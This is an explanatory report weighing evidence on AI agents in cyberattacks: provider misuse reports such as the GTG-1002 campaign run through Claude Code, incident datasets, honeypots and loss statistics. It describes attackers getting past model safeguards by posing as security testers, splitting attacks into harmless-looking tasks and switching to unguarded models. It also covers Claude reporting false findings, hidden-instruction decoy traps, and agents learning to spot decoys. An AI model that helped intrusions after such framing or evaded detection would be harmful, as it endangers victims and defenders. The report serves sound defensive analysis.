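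The trial also shows how poorly a benchmark can predict performance on a real network. On Cybench, the set of short capture-the-flag tasks mentioned earlier, GPT-5 solved 45.9% with the CyAgent scaffold and 48.6% with ARTEMIS, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university's network, where the agent had to keep track of thousands of machines, switching from CyAgent to ARTEMIS nearly tripled the same model's score, from 19.4 to 53.2. The choice of scaffold also affected safeguards, since Claude Code refused to take part with a model that ARTEMIS used without any refusals.

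The university's IT staff knew about the trial and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which made the task easier. The models date from 2025, and later ones do much better on the tests described in earlier sections, so the ranking is probably out of date. A Stanford grant and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI supported the work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do a professional's job. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from real freelance projects, including product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and it succeeds if human judges find its work at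 least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% at high effort, equivalent to about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

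Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same set-up.

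Human judges were essential. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but the AI judge then overrated newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, where people gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, where people gave 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude, misshapen 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see the flaws. A company that graded its own demonstration with an AI judge could therefore unintentionally overstate its agent's success two- or threefold.

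The results also limit the usefulness of task length, which AISI uses to track progress in hacking. That measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. On the Remote Labor Index, agents do about as well on long projects as on short ones, and they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music.

Cognition's claim in March 2024 that Devin could do paid jobs from Upwork was premature. Nineteen months later, the best agent still failed 39 of every 40 freelance projects on the index. But that failure rate was a poor guide to the following year, because the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Cognition's video was still inaccurate, but the rise means that a debunked demonstration can describe what ordinary products will do a year or two later. People preparing for agents' effects should therefore record the date of every failure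 and success, and test again with current models before relying on either.

An agent at 41.3% still falls short of the professional on most projects. A client who used an agent would need someone who can judge its work, and for a 3D model or an architect's plan, that person is often another professional.

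## Reports of misuse by AI companies and security firms

In the tests and trials described so far, someone had usually given permission for the attack. Evidence that criminals and spies use agents comes mainly from the companies that run the models and from security firms. Both have products to sell, and they rarely see a whole attack.

### What a model provider can see

A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it can check what users ask for and what the model answers. Automated filters flag suspicious accounts, and investigators read the records, ban the accounts and warn any victims they can identify. Investigators can't see what a chatbot's user does with its advice. They learn more when the user runs an agent, because it sends the result of each command back to the model, and those results may include the victim's file names and passwords.

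An AI provider can see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Attackers can also run a downloaded model on their own machines, where no provider monitors its use. Some use stolen access keys, which makes the attack appear to come from a paying customer. A provider also seldom finds out what an attacker did with stolen data or how much the victim lost.

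Companies have mixed motives for publishing what they find. Publishing a report warns defenders, but it also serves the commercial motives described earlier and can strengthen the case for rules that would burden competitors. But in each report, the company admits that its safeguards failed. After the case described next, the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025).

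### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from 17 organisations and extort money from them. A person directed those break-ins throughout. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation in which people did much less of the work. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

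The attackers had built a scaffold around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold divided the attack into small tasks for many copies of Claude, which used ordinary open-source hacking tools. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences.

In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours surveying a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in. A person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the plan and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours logging in to a database with stolen passwords, copying account details, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the data by its value for espionage. A person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take.

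Claude also gave its operators false information. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic's most quoted claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but the company has described that share in several ways. In its full report, Anthropic called it a share of "tactical work", then put the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort". In a shorter post, the company called it 80 to 90% of the campaign. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described it to Congress as a share of the human tasks an attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

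These are different quantities. Measured by time, the person's share in the two examples above could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said this was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

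Anthropic inferred the percentage from the speed, number and pattern of requests. At the busiest times there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing, so a program must have been sending them. But the speed doesn't show how much Claude decided for itself, because a simple script can send requests just as quickly. Anthropic had better evidence because it could read the requests, but it did not publish them.

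Klein also estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate is more useful than a percentage for estimating damage, because it suggests how many more targets a group of a given size could attack. But it is Anthropic's own judgement, and nobody has compared the campaign with a similar one run without AI.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Most of the security researchers who criticised Anthropic's report complained that they could not check it. Investigators who publish a report on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses and digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their networks for the same attackers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that Anthropic had included none. The Stack quoted a security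 consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". China's foreign ministry also said that Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Others questioned how much AI had added. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that attackers could already do everything described in the report with existing tools. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese spies to use an American model whose maker would probably notice them, and suggested that they had wanted to be seen.

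The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released such models, so LeCun was not neutral either.

Beaumont's objection does not contradict Anthropic's main claim. Anthropic agreed that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on existing tools, but considered it new that they had needed so little human labour. Murray thought Claude's errors might explain the low success rate. The attackers broke into four of 30 targets, or about 13%, but that rate is low only if similar groups do better without AI, and neither Murray nor Anthropic gave a success rate for such groups.

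Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise privately with technology companies and research labs. Some of them may have been able to check Anthropic's account, but the public could not. Later official mentions add little evidence because they repeat what Anthropic had reported. The House committee cited Anthropic's report in its letters, and MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, added an entry that closely follows Anthropic's description.

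News coverage also made the case look bigger than it was. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* groups 34 reports under this one campaign, so counting reports instead of incidents would greatly overstate the number of attacks. CyberScoop reported at the start of its article that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number they had targeted.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

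Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise. It covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which did serious harm. One Russian-speaking group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also took over systems that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to send them malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July, which independently supports the account of the attack, but not of Claude's part in it.

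According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters collected sign-in tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A French-speaking activist acting alone, who paid for none of the AI, used stolen keys to attack political parties and media outlets. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management service, including people's political opinions.

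These cases show agents helping to cause damage, but they don't show how much harm agents add beyond what attackers could already do. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large data thefts.

Anthropic found no hacking that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were easier to get and had fewer protections. Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse of the stronger models.

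### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic chose the September cases because they were unusual. For a broader picture, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The three work at Anthropic. They used MITRE's catalogue to classify what each account had done with Claude:

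| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Making files or code harder to detect | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had entered, which is the skill AISI built its simulated networks to test. Most misuse happened earlier, when attackers were preparing their tools.

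Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was making attackers more dangerous.

The rise could also come from how Anthropic found and chose the accounts. The study included only the banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify. Suppose 300 serious attackers and 600 minor ones were active in each half-year. If investigators documented 100 of the serious attackers and 200 of the minor ones in the first half-year, 33% of the accounts studied would belong to serious attackers. If better detection let them document 250 serious attackers and 200 minor ones in the second, the share would rise to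 56% without any change in what attackers were doing.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share. Anthropic has since adjusted its filters to catch more of the riskiest users, so the share could rise again in a later study for the same reason.

The cut-off between low and medium risk may also exaggerate the change. The most common techniques hardly changed over the year, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. If many accounts scored just below the cut-off in the first half, a small increase in scores would have moved a large share of them into the medium category.

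Use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing (tricking people into giving access) fell by 8.6%. This supports the idea that attackers were using AI in later stages of their attacks, but the changes are much smaller than the jump in risk ratings. How misuse was detected could also have affected the figures.

The scores don't measure damage. Someone who writes working malware can get a high score without using the malware, and Guru and colleagues say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the share of risky accounts in a selected group can't show that growth.

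### What attackers left on their computers

Coding agents often save records of their conversations on the user's computer. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected records that attackers had left exposed. Its 2026 analysis covers several companies' models. In many cases Talos also had the attackers' programs and stolen files, so it could see whether the attack had worked.

One French-speaking operator used AI to turn published research about a flaw in web software into a system for stealing passwords. The target list contained 9,180 machines, and the recovered files appear to come from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. The operator had also collected 138 working configurations for sending email through other people's accounts.

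Other attempts failed at least in part. A Portuguese-speaking user had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without getting in. A Chinese-speaking user's agent found a way to watch recordings from private surveillance cameras, but it could not take control of a server using an exploit it had downloaded and adapted.

Talos found that an attacker's skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Guru and colleagues seem to disagree, because technical skill in their study had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score and so explained about 8% of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

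Both findings could be true, because Anthropic mostly measured what people tried to do with Claude, while Talos could often see the results. A beginner can ask for as many techniques as an expert and still get programs that don't work. The results matter more for estimating damage.

Talos also found that safeguards rarely stopped anyone. Users often got past them by claiming to own the target. When a model refused to help one Spanish-speaking operator attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, the operator switched to a model without safeguards, so the first model's provider would have seen only the refusal. In at least one attack, the operator's agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

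Talos could study only attackers careless enough to leave records, so the most skilled ones are probably missing from its findings. It writes that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", but does not report how many attackers it studied or how that number changed. It also advises companies to adopt AI for defence, and its owner, Cisco, sells security products.

### When two sets of records match

For some attacks, Google can see both the attacker's use of AI and the effect on the victim, because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on both sources and describes attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Google also reported finding the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but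 Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. If so, the exploit is evidence of what criminals can make with AI, but it should not count as damage.

A case from October 2025 has stronger support because two companies found evidence separately. The security firm Volexity concluded that a hacking group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. It based this partly on the group's pace and some nonsensical decisions. The Stack pointed out in its criticism of Anthropic that Volexity had published technical evidence. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with this group and with another group that the security firm Proofpoint had described. At least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

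Volexity saw the attacks and inferred that the attackers had used AI, while OpenAI saw that use directly. Because the two companies' accounts match, the case is hard to dismiss as advertising. However, these attackers used ChatGPT for help with phishing and writing scripts, which is much less than Anthropic claims GTG-1002 did with Claude.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propagandists using ChatGPT for similar everyday tasks. The people behind one influence operation used it to write posts, manage fake accounts and polish their own work reports.

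### Two false alarms

In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, whose researchers had used a publicly available OpenAI model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, as CyberScoop describes. It is therefore evidence of capability rather than criminal use, and should be left out of counts of AI attacks.

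*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a larger mistake by claiming that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. Security researchers criticised the paper, and MIT withdrew it.

Siegel and colleagues attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to groups that they considered users of AI. That does not show that AI played a part in each attack. For example, Talos found AI tools throughout the servers of one criminal who had hijacked hundreds of computers to mine cryptocurrency. Counting by group would classify that attack as AI-driven, even though the recovered conversations did not connect AI to the mining software.

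All 2,272 attacks came from eight groups, so the result depends heavily on how the paper classified each group. LockBit alone accounted for 815 attacks. If LockBit is reclassified as not using AI, the share falls to 52%, and if Akira, with 314 attacks, is reclassified too, it falls to 41%. For Akira's use of AI, the paper cites a web page whose headline described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the 80% figure covers two earlier years.

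## Counts of AI-assisted attacks and measured losses

The withdrawn MIT paper counted attacks by criminal group, while several public databases count each incident separately. This avoids the paper's mistake, but the databases can include only incidents that someone has published, and they differ on what counts as an incident.

### How incident databases are built

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor searches these groups for AI incidents, so it misses any attack that no journalist wrote about. It can also record a study of hundreds of attackers as a single event. Its entry for Anthropic's study of 832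 banned accounts is titled *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary adds that the trend has "disrupted critical infrastructure", although the study's scores don't measure damage.

Another entry, the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), contradicts itself. According to the summary, AI-driven attacks stole data, but according to the explanation below it, the autonomous attacks failed because they couldn't get past logins, and the same hacker stole data manually with conventional methods. Someone who only counted entries would record this as a damaging AI attack.

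The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public and experts. MIT, which uses a language model to classify the submitted reports, warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. Some entries don't involve an attacker. The database's *Information security* list includes a November 2026 incident in which staff at the US National Security Agency lost access to a classified network while the agency was installing patches, reportedly because of AI-assisted security research.

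A general database of cyberattacks would not supply the missing total either. EuRepoC, a European database that focuses on politically significant attacks, deliberately leaves out many criminal ransomware attacks on companies. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has 7,725 entries, but these include research as well as real-world incidents.

### The AI Hacking Incidents dataset

The security writer Daniel Miessler built a narrower list in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much attackers use AI. On 17 November, his list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), contained 289 operations since January 2023. A model provider, security firm, government or news outlet has described each operation, and AI use is stated or credibly suspected in all of them.

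Every entry has a grade for the evidence that the attacker used AI. "Confirmed" means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said so and has direct evidence, such as the provider's logs or malware that calls a language model. "Strong" means that a credible firm or agency has inferred AI use from traces, such as comments in the attacker's code that look machine-written. "Suspected" means that the evidence is weak, which includes cases where it is an attacker's boast.

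| Category | Incidents | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence confirmed | 146 | 51% |
| Evidence strong | 110 | 38% |
| Evidence suspected | 33 | 11% |
| AI ran the attack on its own | 25 | 9% |
| AI ran it semi-autonomously | 67 | 23% |
| AI assisted a person | 197 | 68% |
| Two or more independent publishers | 57 | 20% |
| One independent publisher | 201 | 70% |
| Known only through an incident database | 31 | 11% |

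An incident can be "confirmed" based on a single publisher's report. Only 57 incidents have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents (61%) do not. For example, Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 spying campaign would meet the definition even if no one else corroborated it.

The grades also don't reflect whether anyone suffered a loss. The list includes failed attempts, such as calls in which someone imitated the voice of the chief executive of LastPass or Ferrari. It includes fraud as well as hacking, and all five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces. The amount of work AI did doesn't indicate the size of the loss either. In January 2024, criminals used a faked video call to trick the engineering firm Arup into paying about $25 million. The dataset classifies AI's role in that case as assisting a person, but the loss would be very large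 for any of the agent attacks described so far.

### What the rise in 2026 could mean

The dataset has more than twice as many incidents for 2026 as for 2025, with six weeks of the year still to come:

| Year | Incidents | AI ran the attack, at least semi-autonomously | Share | AI assisted a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% | 27 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% | 67 |
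| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% | 98 |

Attacks that AI ran rose sixfold, while attacks in which it assisted a person rose by less than 50%. The simplest explanation is that attackers started using agents much more, as the test results in earlier sections would lead one to expect. If journalists and security firms had simply become more interested in AI hacking, both counts should have grown by about the same proportion.

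Differences in reporting could also explain part of the change. By 2026, a criminal using a chatbot to write phishing emails was hardly news, but an agent breaking into a company still was. AI companies also have more to report about an attack when an agent carries it out. A single publication can also add several incidents at once. For example, all five entries for February 2024 are government-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named in a joint announcement.

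Miessler compiled the list over a few weeks in late 2026, when recent reports were probably easier to find than old ones, which would exaggerate the rise. Delays in discovery make the rise look smaller, because some of this year's attacks will come to light only next year. In September 2026, for example, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported hacking attempts that agents had made in May and June and that had gone unnoticed until then.

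The dataset has 289 entries, far fewer than the number of people who have used AI for hacking. Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts, so at least 543 of them cannot have their own entry.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 open-source scaffolds for attacking computers. Fourteen of them, or 9%, have turned up in real attacks, and seven have links to confirmed breaches. Investigators rarely recover an attacker's scaffold, so some of the other 140 may also have been used in attacks.

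### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner leaves open to attack in order to record what intruders do. The owner sees every visitor, including those whose attacks no company would publish. Identifying the AI agents among them is difficult because most attacks on the internet come from simple scripts that repeat fixed commands.

In 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, set up decoy servers to detect AI agents among intruders. The servers showed intruders text with hidden instructions for a language model. A script would ignore text such as a riddle about the first US president, but an agent might answer it. A person might answer too, so Palisade also measured the delay. In its own trials, agents often replied within about 1.5 seconds, while people usually took longer.

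By December 2025 the decoys had recorded 16,629,593 interactions, according to Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Fourteen visitors had responded to the hidden instructions, and three of them had also been fast enough to count as confirmed agents, or about one for every 5.5 million interactions.

This figure is a poor estimate of how common agents were. A test that wrongly flagged one interaction in a million would have produced about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 that Palisade found, although the speed check makes the remaining three more convincing. The figure also counts interactions rather than attackers, and one internet address alone made 156,368 attempts. The decoys were ordinary servers with weak passwords, which scripts find by scanning the whole internet, so an attacker who sends an agent after a particular company would not come across them.

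Newer agents are also harder to catch this way. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly train models to reject hidden instructions. Their alternative is a decoy that withholds something useful until the agent provides information that helps identify it. For example, a decoy might offer passwords for a company's servers but release them only after the visitor writes a short record explaining the change it is making. Models differ in the wording and details they use, so a program can compare the text with samples from known models and pick the closest match. Other traps identify the scaffold, the software that runs the agent. One delays its response to a request and measures how long the scaffold waits before giving up.

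Pasquini and colleagues express the usefulness of a trap *g* as

δ(*g*) = E[TV(*g*(A), *g*(A′))],

where *g*(A) is the distribution of what attacker A enters and TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. The average is over pairs of different attackers. A trap scores 0 if every attacker enters the same thing and 1 if their answers never overlap. A login box that everyone tries with "admin" would score close to 0, and a request for a paragraph of free text scores higher.

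In laboratory tests, this method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. It identified the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them. But every visitor in these tests was an agent, so the 90% measures only how well the method tells models apart. Anyone counting attacks needs to know how often it would mistake a script or a person for an agent on the open internet, which these tests don't show.

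Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the signs of a decoy, and in 19% when they didn't. If attackers adopt such instructions, decoys will detect fewer agents even as the number of agents grows.

### Amazon's 94-step intruder

The most detailed recent observation of an attack by an AI agent comes from Amazon, whose MadPot network has tens of thousands of decoys. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a decoy that posed as a server connecting language models to outside tools and offered fake tools that appeared to give out passwords and run commands. The agent chose the password tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tried the fake passwords and opened a second connection.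 It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, including setting up scheduled jobs that would let it return.

Amazon says this was an AI agent working with almost no human help. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, a Russian news report, says only that it was probably one. Speed and flawless typing show that no person was typing, but scripts are fast and accurate too. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, recorded a script that stole 53 sets of fake Amazon credentials in six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. The script also pretended to be various AI companies' web crawlers. A careless analyst could have mistaken its speed and the crawler names for signs of AI.

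The better evidence is that Amazon's visitor adapted. The fake tools were custom-made, so nobody could have written a script for them in advance, although a script that searched for the word "credentials" might have chosen the right one. The visitor also tried five ways of moving the test data and switched whenever one failed, according to the Taiwanese news report *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026). A programmer could script those alternatives, but switching between them is more natural for an agent. Amazon is therefore probably right that the visitor was an agent. Still, this is one visitor to one decoy, it harmed nobody, and it can't show how many other visitors were agents.

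Amazon also reported that attempts to exploit flaws in AI software rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, an increase of 800%. These figures count attempts against AI systems, whoever made them. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) mentions the increase and the 12.7-minute intrusion in the same sentence, so a hurried reader might conclude that agents caused the increase.

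Many of the people behind such attacks just want to use a model without paying. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 14 decoy AI servers run by the security company Vectoral received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything, and roughly three-quarters of all requests just checked what was installed, which a script can do.

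### Losses and the speed of attacks

Total losses, the number of victims and the speed of attacks can be measured without knowing which attacks involved an AI agent. If agents are adding greatly to the damage, at least one of these measures should grow faster than before.

Criminals stole $629.7 million in cryptocurrency in April 2026, the highest monthly total since February 2025, according to the cryptocurrency news site HODL FM. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the same month, but the coincidence means little because a monthly total can depend on one or two large thefts. In February 2025, a single theft from the exchange Bybit came to about $1.5 billion, more than twice the total for April 2026. Dollar totals also rise and fall with cryptocurrency prices.

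Broader totals are steadier but take longer to appear. The FBI adds up the losses people report to its internet crime centre and publishes the total the following spring, so it has no total for 2026 yet. It reported more than $16 billion for 2024, a third more than for 2023, although Miessler's dataset contains no AI-run attacks for either year. If losses rise by another third in 2026, agents may therefore not have contributed. Much of the FBI's total comes from investment fraud and other confidence tricks, so even a large increase in break-ins might be hard to see in it.

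The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first hacked machine to another. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026). CrowdStrike's earlier reports gave 62 minutes for 2023 and 48 for 2024, so the average was already falling, but it fell faster in 2025. AI agents may have contributed to that change, but a shift towards intruders who log in with stolen passwords would also lower the average, because they don't have to spend time breaking in. CrowdStrike also reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, but that figure is less useful here because it depends on the company's ability to recognise AI.

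In 2024, the median time before an attack aimed at AI software reached a new decoy run by Amazon was 19.5 hours. In 2026 it was 107 minutes, about 11 times faster, and the shortest time was 87 seconds. Defenders have less time to secure a new AI server. But more people now scan for access to AI models because stolen access has become more valuable, and more frequent scanning would shorten the delay even if none of the scanners used AI.

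Two other common measures are harder to interpret. Most ransomware counts come from websites on which gangs name victims who have not paid. These counts leave out victims who paid quickly, include some false claims, and can drop after a police raid even if the technology hasn't changed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of security flaws that attackers are known to have used. AI could lengthen it by helping attackers, but also by helping researchers find more flaws, some of which attackers then use against people who haven't installed the fix. The catalogue also lists each flaw once, regardless of how many victims it harmed.

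The figures available for 2026 have moved in the direction that people worried about agents would predict, but each change could also be explained by something other than agents. A large, sudden jump in losses would be harder to attribute to other causes, and the year's most widely feared attack could have produced one.

### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited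 access to their sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The attacks on the decoys show that someone had a working exploit within five days. If an exploit were enough to cause mass damage, the damage should have been worst in those five days, because so many sites had not yet installed the fixes. The outcome is therefore evidence against the prediction that attackers with AI would overwhelm websites almost at once. It is weaker evidence about quieter attacks, since an intruder who got into a server in October might not use that access for months.

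The warnings may also have prevented some of the damage. Website owners who had read them installed the fixes quickly or shut visitors out, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had waited for the usual maintenance day. Their response also caused disruption, including lost access for readers and long nights for engineers. An estimate of the damage from AI-discovered flaws should include that disruption, even when no criminal uses the flaw.

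### The October argument over an attack wave

The main example in Fortune's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) is a hacker who sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites from 25 September onwards. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. Researchers estimated that the AI models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. According to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), the hacker speaks Chinese and used a system called Cairn.

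The agents succeeded against about 8% of their targets, and each attempt cost around $4. At that price, attackers can afford a low success rate. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that this "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said autonomous attacks were becoming more common mainly because the models had improved at coding and using other software. She added that attackers could also use cheaper models that anyone can download.

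Fortune's second example was an attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform. An AI model attacked it for 48 hours, according to its founder, and the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users. Some users lost as much as $1,700. Few other reports give a victim's loss in dollars. For the 100 companies, Forlini gives the attacker's costs but no losses. The number of companies is a poor measure of the harm, because a break-in at Deere, for example, could mean anything from a defaced web page to stolen designs.

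Two days later Sean Lawson, who studies the rhetoric of American cybersecurity debates, published *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026). He criticised an essay by the AI commentator Gary Marcus that listed attacks on banks, a Latin American "cybercartel", deepfakes and other problems as signs of a single growing crisis. Lawson calls this conflation and argues that combining unrelated problems makes the threat look larger and makes it harder to work out what to do about any of them.

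Lawson's best example is an attack on supermarket refrigeration systems in France on 11 October. Marcus wrote that agents may have facilitated it, but the page he linked to did not mention agents. Experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices that were needlessly exposed to the internet. Lawson also criticised Chandrasekaran, who had told the Associated Press that an AI company's experiment might have caused the attack. Lawson objects that phrases such as "may have been facilitated by agents" are almost impossible to refute, and that readers tend to forget the "may".

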